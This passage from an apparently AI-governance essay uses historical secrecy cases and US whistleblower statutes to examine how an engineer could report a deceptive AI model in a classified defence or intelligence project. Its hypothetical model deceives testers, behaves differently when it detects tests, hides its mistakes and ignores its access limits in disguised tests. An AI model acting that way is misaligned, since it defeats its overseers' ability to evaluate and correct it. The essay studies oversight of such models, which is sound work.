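The military has a separate reporting system. The defense secretary reports each year on compartmented programs to the committees that authorize and fund the military. The secretary may leave the most sensitive programs out of that report and describe them only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The imagined engineer works for a defense agency, so her project would probably come under this system. A few legislators might know that the project existed, what it cost and roughly what the model was for.

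They might not learn of her finding, because neither set of rules mentions misaligned models. An intelligence agency could reasonably report a model that had ruined an operation as a significant failure, but it would find it harder to classify a model that did its job well but deceived its testers.

There are good reasons to limit briefings. Eight people can keep a secret better than 535 can, and an administration may tell them more if it trusts them. A party leader can also take an objection straight to the president. But two well-documented cases suggest that limited briefings tend to fail because the leaders don't understand what they have heard.

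### A letter in a sealed envelope

In October 2001, President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants the law normally required, and to collect communications records in bulk. The White House told a few congressional leaders. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day.

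Rockefeller pointed out that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or counsel. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms so he could later prove what he had written. The *New York Times* revealed the program to the public in December 2005, and Rockefeller released the letter a few days later.

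The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said Rockefeller had repeatedly supported the program in front of Cheney, and accused him of feigning helplessness when a senator has many ways to put pressure on the executive branch. Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have asked for a closed meeting of the whole committee or tried to block a nomination until he got a lawyer. But he would have had to do this without telling most of his colleagues why, and without knowing how good his objections were.

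In March 2004, after senior Justice Department officials refused to certify that part of the program was legal, the White House called congressional leaders to a briefing. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders had agreed the program should continue. Rockefeller and two other Democrats who attended denied this, and there was no agreed record of the briefing to settle the dispute.

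In 2008, after the program became public, Congress passed a law allowing much of the surveillance of foreign targets to continue under a court's supervision. Members and courts had to debate what the NSA was doing before they could attach conditions to it, and for four years the only members who knew about the program could not hold that debate.

The engineer's finding would be at least as hard for a single legislator to assess. An official might tell a senator that a model "shows some sensitivity to test conditions" and that staff are looking into it. The senator would need an expert to explain that this could make the model's safety record almost worthless, but might not be allowed to consult one.

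### What the CIA told its overseers

Rockefeller complained that he could not evaluate what he heard. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that much of what it had heard about the CIA's secret prisons was wrong. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of agency records, and the committee published a summary of the results in December 2014. CIA interrogators had subjected at least 39 detainees to harsh techniques that included waterboarding.

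The CIA first described the techniques to the committee's leaders in September 2002, after interrogators had begun using them. It did not tell the other members until 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. The committee concluded that the CIA had impeded oversight by Congress and the White House, and had given both inaccurate accounts of how it ran the program and what the program achieved.

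President Bush may have known less than the committee's leaders. CIA records contained no sign that the agency had briefed him on the specific techniques before April 2006, by which time interrogators had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees. The CIA answered that its records were incomplete and that Bush recalled in his memoir discussing the techniques with George Tenet, then the agency's director, and approving them in 2002. But Tenet had told the agency's inspector general that he never discussed the techniques with Bush. Investigators had access to millions of pages but could not establish when Bush had learned of the program.

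Warnings from inside the CIA met resistance too. Some staff at the first secret prison were deeply disturbed by what they saw in August 2002 and questioned whether it should go on. When they sent cables raising doubts about its legality, a senior official told them that such language was not helpful. Early in 2003 the agency's chief of interrogations wrote that he expected the program to end in disaster and wanted no further part in it. Four years later, when a senator asked whether any personnel had expressed reservations, CIA director Michael Hayden answered that he was not aware of any.

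Hayden had taken over in 2006, so he may not have known. That would make the case more worrying for the imagined engineer, because an honest director can give Congress a false answer if nobody passes the warning up to him. A committee that could speak to the interrogators directly would not have had to rely on what he knew.

In its formal response, the CIA admitted that it had made serious mistakes and given Congress and others some inaccurate information, but it denied systematically or intentionally misleading anyone. Defenders of the agency pointed out that the White House, not the CIA, had limited how many members could be told about the program. Most Republicans on the committee rejected the report's main conclusions and criticized the staff for relying on documents without interviewing the officials involved.

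These are fair objections to the committee's claims about intent, which documents alone may not settle. They do much less to rebut the finding that most members heard nothing for four years. The committee eventually got an unusually thorough account because its staff had the agency's internal messages and years to compare them with what officials had told Congress. Such an inquiry takes too long to catch a fault in an AI model that a lab will replace within months, but it could still discover that a lab or an agency had ignored the fault.

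### Mythos and the classified systems

In June 2026, a secret finding about an AI model quickly reached a member of Congress, who made it public. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

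Later that month, an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. Anthropic and intelligence agencies had been testing highly sensitive government systems together through the company's program for finding flaws in important software. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

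Finding a flaw in a system is different from breaking into it. If Warner was right, an adversary with a similar model might have been able to read American secrets within hours. On the official's account, the agencies had a list of flaws to repair and perhaps some time to repair them. Rudd may have simplified the result for a senator, or Warner may have simplified Rudd's description for the hearing. The official may also have played down an embarrassing result. Outsiders have no good way to choose between these explanations. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that nobody had disclosed which systems were involved.

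The claim changed further as it spread. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* changed "our" systems to the NSA's in its headline and, citing *The Economist*, placed the remark at an Intelligence Committee hearing. Virtual Uncle, a personal blog, traced a popular screenshot that falsely announced that the NSA had confirmed the break-in. The blog also quotes a longer version of Warner's remark, in which he used the secret result to argue that the country could not rely on voluntary testing alone, since a less ethical company might have built the model. Most of the people who repeated the result left out this argument.

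Warner was in a better position than Rockefeller was in 2003. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in its proceedings, though their colleagues can discipline them for revealing secrets. As vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, Warner can also ask the NSA for the test records, and he has cleared staff who can read them. The senators on the Banking Committee, who oversee banks that might face the same kind of attack, heard one sentence. They could not check it or easily find out whether the banks' systems had similar flaws.

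The speed of disclosure in this case is encouraging. Rudd told Warner about an alarming result, and Warner had told the public within months of the model's first appearance in April. But the result concerned the model's capability. Mythos had looked for vulnerabilities because its testers wanted it to, and nothing in either account suggests that it deceived anyone or exceeded its instructions. The NSA had good reasons to tell Congress about such a result, since it supports requests for money to repair its systems. An agency would have less reason to report that a model it had deployed was misaligned, because it would be reporting a fault in its own judgment.

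A capability claim is also easier to settle than a misalignment claim. Testers can look for the file a model took to show whether it got into a system. A senator would have trouble deciding whom to believe if experts disagreed about whether the engineer's model was hiding its mistakes or just making them.

### What Congress could find out in late 2026

The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos released to the public. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, and said the government's concern did not justify the order. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the administration to withdraw it, arguing that Mythos was good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

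According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the department apparently acted because another company had told it about a loophole in the models' restrictions. Nothing indicates that the order was related to the test Warner described. The order shows that officials will act very quickly, and with legal force, on a report about a dangerous model when they take it seriously. But the public justification was so vague that legislators could not easily tell whether the evidence supported the order or whether the administration's quarrel with Anthropic had influenced it.

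In June, the Brennan Center called Congress "missing in action." The center wanted hearings and investigations, binding security standards, and money for technical experts in government. It noted that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Congress could require that authority to report to congressional committees, a duty that the June order on frontier testing does not impose on the NSA.

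Members of Congress asked about CAISI's silence in August, but it had not resumed publishing by early November. Later that month, the White House issued new rules for agency witnesses and contractors that made such questions harder to pursue. A committee can issue a subpoena, but enforcing it against an unwilling administration can take years in court. What members learn in closed briefings stays out of the public record, so some may know much more than their public questions suggest.

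Congress can still refuse to fund a secret project, the power that worried the War Department in 1945. It could withhold money for a classified AI project until a few members and a cleared engineer they chose had seen the test results. Patterson offered Engel figures on land, housing and roads because Engel had asked about those. A member who asks an agency only about an AI project's cost and schedule will probably be told only about cost and schedule.

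## Whether outside experts and the public were told of hazards

People who work or live near a hazard can sometimes protect themselves if they know about it, and outside experts can sometimes find a fault that insiders missed. Secret programs have often told neither group about hazards. Official inquiries and declassified records show how this happened in several nuclear and military programs, although negligence and poor design sometimes did more damage than the secrecy.

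### Experiments hidden to avoid lawsuits

Doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into patients to learn how the metal spreads through the body and leaves it. When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the project's work in January 1947, it had to decide whether to release the results. President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) in 1994 to investigate this and similar research.

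According to *The AEC's Reaction*, part of ACHRE's 1995 report, the project's former deputy medical director had recommended declassifying a paper on two of the patients because he thought it revealed only what the official guide allowed. In February 1947 an AEC declassification officer disagreed. The officer thought the patients had probably consented, but the paper did not say so, and without the right documents the government could face "a devastating lawsuit".

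On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this concern into a general instruction. The blog post *U.S. AEC document* (Valtin, 2012) contains the text. Haywood wanted no document on human experiments released if it might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and he told staff to classify such documents as secret. He did not mention national security, and he exempted papers on treatments that benefited patients.

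The AEC's new ethical rules made the secrecy worse. In 1947 its general manager required that experiments on patients offer some hope of benefit and that doctors document the patients' consent. The AEC would declassify earlier experiments only if they had met the same conditions, and none of the 17 plutonium injections had. In July the directors of two divisions at Argonne National Laboratory said that releasing the plutonium papers would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still refused to release them.

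The AEC used the results itself. A 1950 report on the injections became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971. In 1947, the AEC's medical division had argued that outside laboratories did not need the data because they had no plutonium to experiment with. This need-to-know rule limited the data to people who handled plutonium and excluded the patients and their families.

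The secrecy could harm workers more because some were still at risk. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) describes documents showing that government doctors did not tell workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that they had illnesses probably caused by radiation. Officials also tried to suppress a study showing that exposure standards for government employees had been too lax. They feared "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees".

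ACHRE found that officials had rarely classified the existence of human radiation research since about 1950, and it accepted that some secrecy had been justified. From 1951, presidential orders also limited classification to national security. But officials kept information from the public without classifying it. They told participants in some discussions of defense research that the information was unclassified but should not go to the press. As late as the early 1970s, bad publicity was reportedly cited as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections.

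The officials may not have thought they were abusing the rules. ACHRE notes that some may have believed that damage to public opinion itself endangered national security. An official who thinks a secret AI project is vital to the country could reason the same way about the imagined engineer's report, and would then see no conflict with today's ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

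### A reactor study withheld until 1973

In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, which estimated that a major accident at a large nuclear power plant could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC came to regret publishing it. Time later wrote that the study's example had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument by a critic.

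Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update in 1964. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that Brookhaven National Laboratory's new estimates were worse because reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the 1965 figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The estimate of deaths had risen about thirteenfold.

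Neither study properly calculated how likely such an accident was. The AEC hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, to do this, hoping to put the damage estimates in context. From limited operating data, the contractor concluded that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. For a future fleet of 1,000 reactors, that allowed as many as

1,000 × 1/500 = 2

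major accidents a year. This was an upper limit, and it was high partly because reactors had not been running for long. Even 1,500 years of combined operation without an accident would only just rule out a rate above one in 500, at the usual 95% level of confidence, since

(1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The AEC did not publish the update. According to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the AEC feared the figures would increase opposition to new reactors and released them only in 1973, after the Union of Concerned Scientists made a Freedom of Information request. WISE has an obvious interest in this account, but the motive is plausible given the trouble the 1957 study had caused. That the request succeeded also suggests the update contained few military secrets.

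The AEC had some reason to worry that a figure of 45,000 deaths without a probability could mislead people. But the people deciding whether to accept a large reactor nearby had only the older, much lower figure. The AEC could have published both numbers and explained why the probability was so uncertain. Outside experts could then have worked on that problem eight years sooner. A major federal study of accident probabilities came out in 1975.

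### Control rods that could raise a reactor's power

The Soviet RBMK reactor had a more immediate fault. In a nuclear reactor, uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, and those neutrons split more atoms. Operators keep the power steady by moving neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core. In an emergency, they shut the reactor down by driving the rods in together, which is called a scram.

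Most RBMK control rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When an operator fully withdrew a rod, the graphite hung in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power in the lower core could briefly rise. The absorbing part arrived slowly because the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

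The effect was most dangerous when operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods and the chain reactions in the upper and lower halves of the core were running almost independently. A rise in power near the bottom then turned more cooling water into steam. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power rose further.

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant was in this condition during a test on 26 April 1986, when a power surge destroyed the reactor. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, an IAEA advisory group concluded that nobody knew for certain what started the surge, but thought the rods had probably been a decisive contributing factor.

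Soviet engineers had known about the rods for years. A Soviet commission reported that staff first identified the effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. A letter translated by Forgotten Chernobyl reported the Ignalina measurements to the head of an organization identified only by a code. It also reported that slightly smaller effects had already appeared at Chernobyl's units 3 and 4, which suggests that engineers discovered the effect earlier than the commission believed.

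The measured effects were small. Lowering 24 emergency rods at Ignalina initially added about 3% of the amount needed for a chain reaction to grow almost instantly. This may help explain why engineers were not alarmed, but at Chernobyl the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods from a much less stable core.

### What secrecy contributed at Chernobyl

According to INSAG-7, the reactor's chief designer warned the other RBMK plants about the rods' effect and said that he would correct the design, but he did not. His organization also announced limits on how far operators could withdraw the rods, then never imposed them. Many people apparently thought that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The imagined engineer might also be told that the conditions in her disguised tests would never occur.

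Secrecy explains little of this failure. The designers produced a reactor that fell well short of Soviet safety standards, and regulators approved it anyway. The regulators were not independent and could not resist pressure to keep producing electricity. Even if a newspaper had published the Ignalina measurements, replacing the rods would still have required money.

Poor communication made the staff at Chernobyl less able to protect themselves. They did not know the nature or causes of a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, which some experts consider a forerunner of the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA group blames a lack of communication between the plants' operators but does not say how much of it was due to official secrecy.

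The staff received new rules after the Leningrad accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that they had to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods remained in the core. They thought the rule was meant to help them distribute power evenly. Nobody had clearly told them that withdrawing more rods could also make the reactor unstable and its emergency shutdown dangerous. People who know a rule but not the danger it prevents are more likely to break it when it is inconvenient, as the operators did on the night of the Chernobyl accident.

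Dyatlov rejected the criticism of the staff and argued in the same magazine that no reactor should run if it can explode in unavoidable operating conditions. He was defending his own conduct, but INSAG-7 supports part of his case. It found that several actions once described as violations had not broken any rules, although it criticized some of the operators' decisions very harshly.

Soviet officials concealed more after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts put almost all the blame on the operators and did not reveal the flaw in the rods. The international group found their explanation plausible and repeated it. But some Western analysts who tried to reproduce the accident from the Soviet data could not get the power to rise as described, so they looked for a missing cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at another conference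 in 1987.

Outsiders with incomplete information took little more than a year to work out a fault that insiders had known about since at least 1983. INSAG-7 concludes that an independent review before the accident would surely have exposed the reactor's defects. Soviet secrecy probably made such a review less likely, though the government could have commissioned one from its own cleared scientists.

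### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

A B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment. Three civilian engineers were among the dead, and their widows sued the government. They asked for the Air Force's accident report, but the government refused, saying its release would reveal military secrets. The trial judge ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed.

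The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1953 by six votes to three. According to ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*, the ruling established that the government could claim a privilege for military secrets without revealing the information it wanted to protect. The widows reluctantly settled for a total of $170,000.

The Air Force declassified the investigation reports in 1996. *Original state secrets case papers not fraud, court* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005) recounts that they contained little about the plane's mission but showed that the base commander, mechanics and crew had been negligent. The families went back to court, alleging government fraud. A federal appeals court unanimously rejected the claim in 2005 because there was an "obviously reasonable" interpretation under which the Air Force's original statements were true.

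Whether or not anyone lied, the Supreme Court accepted the secrecy claim without reading the report. The Federation of American Scientists describes a book on the case by the legal scholar Louis Fisher, who thought the justices could have examined the report privately. A judge who read it might have withheld details of the equipment while letting the widows see what the mechanics had done wrong.

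The Air Force could still correct its maintenance despite the secrecy, because its own investigators had written the report. But the secrecy meant that a lawsuit could not force it to act. People injured by a classified AI model could have the same difficulty proving that its operators had ignored a warning.

### Fallout from the Bravo test

The miscalculated Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 also spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands. A letter from Brookhaven National Laboratory (1973) estimates that the people of Rongelap received about 175 roentgens of radiation. Twenty-eight American servicemen on Rongerik received about 69, partly because less fallout landed there and they took precautions.

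The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, whose crew returned home ill. The fishermen, like Hugging Face in 2026, had no duty to keep an American secret. Japanese newspapers soon reported what had happened to them. In February 1955, almost a year after the test, the AEC published a statement explaining that fallout from a large bomb could endanger people across thousands of square miles.

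In a July 1956 letter to Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) acknowledged that the Bravo test had made the importance of fallout clear. Public concern after the test had led the National Academy of Sciences to study the effects of radiation. The commission called that study and a British one competent and well written, and hoped they would improve public understanding.

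Disclosure was more likely after the Bravo test because the AEC could not deny that fallout had made people ill. The workers at Oak Ridge had no comparable way to learn what their doctors knew.

### What an enemy could have used

Some of the secrecy in these cases protected real military information, and releasing everything at once would have been careless. Fallout samples can help an expert infer how a bomb works, and the Soviet Union would have liked to know about the equipment on the B-29. A detailed study of how to cause the worst possible reactor accident could interest a saboteur.

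But the people at risk seldom needed those details. Operators could have followed a rule against withdrawing nearly all the control rods, and understood the reason for it, without full reactor drawings. The AEC could describe how far fallout traveled without describing the bomb.

Officials also tended to keep secrets long after the reasons for them had weakened. In 1945, a committee of scientists under Richard Tolman advised the Manhattan Project that disclosure was in the country's long-term interest, by which it meant years rather than decades. But ACHRE found that information that was initially secret often stayed secret.

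Concealing a hazard can do more harm than the hazard itself. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments judged that the radiation had probably done less damage than the initial secrecy and the government's later dishonesty. This was a judgment rather than a finding, since lost trust and illness can't be measured in the same units, but the committee had heard many witnesses who no longer believed official assurances about radiation.

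### Cases that never came to light

Every case of suppression described here eventually became public, but records of other secret work have disappeared. ACHRE could not learn much about some secret research because agencies no longer had the documents, and the CIA had destroyed most of its files on MKULTRA, a program of human experiments. How much investigators find also depends on how hard they look. In 1993 congressional auditors reported 13 cases in which the government had secretly and deliberately released radiation into the environment. After further searches, the Defense and Energy Departments reported far more.

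Gaps in the record can also make secrecy look worse than it was. If engineers in a secret program report a hazard and their managers fix it, nobody is likely to sue or hold an inquiry, and historians may never notice. Harm that secrecy prevented is even harder to see, because a saboteur who gave up when he could not find a reactor's plans may have left no record of trying.

Some invented numbers show how misleading the known cases could be. Suppose that secret programs produce 1,000 hazards, and that officials handle 900 of them properly and suppress warnings about the other 100. Historians eventually learn of 40% of the suppressed cases, because many end in scandals, but of only 2% of those handled well. They then know of 40 suppressed cases and 18 good ones, so the share of known cases that involve suppression is

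40 / (40 + 18) ≈ 0.69.

The historians would find suppression in 69% of the cases they knew about, although it occurred in only 10% of all cases. They would also not know about 60 suppressed warnings. Famous cases can therefore make suppression look more common than it is while leaving out most of the people it harmed.

A fairer test would cover a whole set of secret records, whether or not they had caused a scandal. Senator John Kerry came close when his committee reviewed thousands of classified documents about American prisoners of war and missing servicemen. Moynihan quotes Kerry's estimate that no more than a couple of hundred pages still needed classification. Kerry thought officials had more often classified the rest to hide "negative political information, not secrets". This was one senator's impression of one subject, and it does not show how many of the documents concerned a danger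 to anyone.

Researchers could eventually do the same for secret AI projects by drawing a random sample of internal fault reports and tracing what happened to each one. This would require labs and agencies to keep both the reports and the test logs behind them. ACHRE found that officials running secret programs often kept too few records for the people they put at risk to learn the consequences later.

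## Whether an employee with a clearance can lawfully raise an alarm

The imagined engineer can lawfully report her finding to several people outside her team, including some in Congress. But whistleblower laws mostly deal with crime, waste and abuse, and her model may be deceptive even if everyone on the project has obeyed the law. How well the law protects her depends on which agency her lab works for and how she words her report.

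### Two laws for contractors' employees

If the lab's customer is an ordinary part of the Defense Department, section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code applies. It prohibits contractors from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing employees who report certain problems to certain people. If the customer is an intelligence agency, section 3234 of title 50, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, applies instead. The NSA is part of the Defense Department but counts as an intelligence agency here.

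| | Defense contractors (10 U.S.C. 4701) | Intelligence contractors (50 U.S.C. 3234) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | Gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, violations of law tied to the contract, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | Any mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, violations of federal law, and the same kind of danger |
| Recipients in Congress | Any member, any committee's representative, and Congress's auditors | The intelligence committees and their members |
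| Recipients in the executive branch | Inspectors general, officials who manage the contract, and law enforcement | The director of national intelligence, inspectors general, the agency's head and its responsible supervisors |
| Recipients in the company | People whose job includes investigating or addressing misconduct | Her own supervisors and managers responsible for the subject |
| Remedy | Reinstatement and back pay, with a jury trial if the agency refuses | Whatever procedure the president provides |

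Both laws cover reports inside the company, where she would probably start. On an intelligence contract, she could tell her team lead, who is in her chain of command. On a defense contract, she would need to tell someone whose job includes dealing with misconduct, and a team lead who only runs tests might not count. The lab may have a good hotline for safety concerns, but if nobody who answers it has a clearance, she can't give them the classified details.

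Neither law lists CAISI, although its testers are among the officials most likely to understand her. Wasil and colleagues recommend a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognize AI emergencies. If an inspector general ran it, both laws would protect callers.

Employees of defense contractors have much better remedies. The engineer would have three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general about a reprisal, and the inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency's head could then order the lab to reinstate her with back pay. If the head refused, or did nothing within 210 days of her complaint, she could sue the lab and ask for a jury. The lab cannot make her sign these rights away. Punishing her would usually be illegal even if a Pentagon official had asked the lab to do it.

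The intelligence law covers a wider range of problems, because mismanagement need not be gross to count, but it leaves enforcement to the president and mentions no right to sue. Congress extended it to contractors' employees only in 2018. Some people may be protected by neither law. The defense law excludes work for any part of the intelligence community, which includes the Army's and Navy's intelligence branches. The intelligence law names six agencies, not including those branches, and covers others only if the president has designated them.

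Neither law allows an uncleared person to read classified information. The engineer may complain to any member of Congress about a defense contract, but she must still keep the classified evidence from the member's uncleared staff.

### How an urgent concern reaches Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set up a procedure for taking classified complaints to Congress. It covers staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies, so the engineer could use it only if her lab's customer was one of those agencies.

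PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2026) reproduces the current text of the main statute. Under it, the engineer reports an "urgent concern" in writing to an inspector general. Once she confirms that she intends to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report "appears credible". If it does, the director of national intelligence has seven days to forward it, with any comments, to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

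A contractor at the NSA can instead use a parallel procedure through the Defense Department's inspector general, which PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (2026) sets out. If she gives the report to the NSA's own inspector general, that office has up to seven days to pass it on. Provided she confirms her intention promptly, Congress should have the report within

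7 + 14 + 7 = 28 days.

The process is fast enough to matter when a complaint concerns a model that a lab will replace within months, but the employee must remember to confirm that she wants to tell Congress, because the 14-day period now starts only when she does. In the older text printed in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the period began when the inspector general received the complaint. Congress changed this in December 2024.

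If the inspector general does not find her report credible, the employee may go to the committees herself. She must first tell the director of national intelligence what she plans to say, then get and follow his instructions for contacting the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and no court can review what the director or the inspector general does.

She may, however, tell a committee member or an aide right away that she has filed a complaint, and when. She can't reveal what it says, but the member would then know there is something to ask about. Few members had that advantage in past secret programs.

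The intelligence community's inspector general can also question contractors' employees and hire outside experts, and an agency cannot withhold records merely because they belong to a compartmented program. Since December 2024, even someone without the right clearance may give an inspector general classified information if she follows the security procedures. A member of the lab's uncleared safety team who came across the secret test results could therefore lawfully report them this way.

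The likely weakness is a lack of technical expertise. An office used to investigating fraud would have two weeks to judge a claim about machine learning, and every cleared specialist it could find might have worked on the model. But the office only has to decide whether the claim appears credible, so a careful investigator could forward the engineer's logs without settling what they mean.

### Whether a misaligned model counts

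An urgent concern can be any "serious or flagrant problem" or "deficiency" in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security. It does not have to involve a crime. The definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy. It also covers false statements to Congress and the willful withholding of important facts from it.

A deceptive model that sorts intercepted messages for the NSA would probably qualify, but one that schedules aircraft repairs would not, because scheduling repairs is not an intelligence activity. The NSA's testing of commercial models under the June 2026 order is harder to classify, because an official could argue that the agency was evaluating a product rather than gathering intelligence.

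The engineer would also need to keep her evidence separate from her advice. Her statement that the model hid its mistakes in disguised tests is a claim about facts, but a recommendation that the agency stop using the model looks more like a policy opinion, and an unsympathetic reader could use it to dismiss the whole complaint. Her case would be stronger if officials had assured a committee that the model was controllable when they already had her results.

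This is not easy for her to work out from the statutes. In 2022 Congress broadened the definition in both versions of the procedure, but the printed text of the Defense Department's version still has the old wording, and the change appears only in the notes. The Congressional Research Service (2021) had listed the clarity and consistency of these laws among the questions for Congress.

If her report is not an urgent concern, the engineer can still rely on the contractor laws' protection for reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. She needs only a reasonable belief that her evidence shows such a danger, so she stays protected even if she is wrong. The difficult requirement is that the danger be "specific". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court applied a similar phrase in the law for civil servants to a police chief's warnings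 about staff shortages. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

A report that the model "may be misaligned" could fail this test. The engineer would do better to write, for example, that the model ignored its access limits in 14 of 20 disguised tests and that the agency plans to connect it to a base's power supply next month. Early warnings about an AI model will often be vague, so her legal protection is weakest at the stage when officials have the most time to act.

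### The Ukraine complaint

The best-known test of the procedure came in August 2019, when an intelligence employee complained about a telephone call in which President Trump had asked the president of Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible. But the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, consulted the Justice Department and did not forward it.

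The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the Director of National Intelligence did not have to send Congress a whistleblower's complaint about the president's phone call with Ukraine's president. Under its reading of the law, the president's conduct on the call could not be an "urgent concern" because it was not part of an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

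The complaint reached Congress mainly because Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that it existed. A subpoena and press reports followed, and the administration released the complaint before the end of the month. The House impeached Trump in December. After the Senate acquitted him, he dismissed Atkinson.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) later argued that Atkinson had relied on secondhand information and biased witnesses. The employee had not heard the call, but the White House's record of it supported the complaint's main claim. This suggests that secondhand evidence can justify a closer look. The engineer would have firsthand evidence from running the tests herself.

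In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. A director could no longer lawfully withhold a credible complaint because he or the Justice Department disagreed about the definition. But in 2019 the committees built public pressure around a single telephone call by the president. That would be much harder with a secret test result that few legislators could understand.

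### A complaint that waited for instructions

A later case exposed the missing deadline. In May 2025 someone filed a complaint alleging that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had withheld access to classified information for political reasons, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The inspector general's office initially found that the allegation did not appear credible, so the complainant could go to Congress directly, but only with security instructions from Gabbard herself.

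The Gang of Eight did not see the complaint until 2 February 2026. According to a letter to Gabbard about the delay (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), she had told the inspector general that her acting general counsel "had never informed" her that she still had to provide the instructions. Three weeks after the Gang of Eight saw the complaint, Warner understood that the complainant still did not have the instructions.

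The complainant's lawyer accused Gabbard of holding up the complaint, which her office denied (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). There may have been genuine security reasons for the delay. KRDO reported that the new inspector general, Christopher Fox, called the intelligence the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a complaint. He wrote that officials would ordinarily describe it to the Gang of Eight only in person.

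The allegation may well have been wrong, as the first reviewer thought. But the law lets an employee approach Congress when the reviewer rejects her complaint, and in this case that step took at least eight months. If the engineer's report were delayed as long, her lab might have replaced the model before a committee heard about it.

### A director with two jobs

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who now forwards urgent concerns, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force. President Trump said the group would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In an interview the month before his appointment, Clayton argued against pausing AI development because other countries would continue.

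If the inspector general finds the engineer's report credible, Clayton has to forward it even if he disagrees with it. But he could attach comments that make it look unimportant, and he would control the instructions if the inspector general rejected it. He can also stop an investigation to protect "vital national security interests", but he must explain this to the intelligence committees within seven days.

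Under the Defense Department's version of the procedure, if an agency's head has a conflict of interest, the inspector general sends the complaint to the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary instead. This might not help much with a complaint about AI, because the director leads the Super Intelligence Force, and one of the defense secretary's under secretaries, Emil Michael, belongs to it. The main statute has no such rule for when the director himself has a conflict.

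Clayton's two jobs could also help, because he can take a warning straight to the president and has more reason than most intelligence chiefs to learn what a deceptive model is. Much depends on whether he sees the engineer's finding as an obstacle to American leadership or as information he needs to maintain that leadership.

### Losing a clearance

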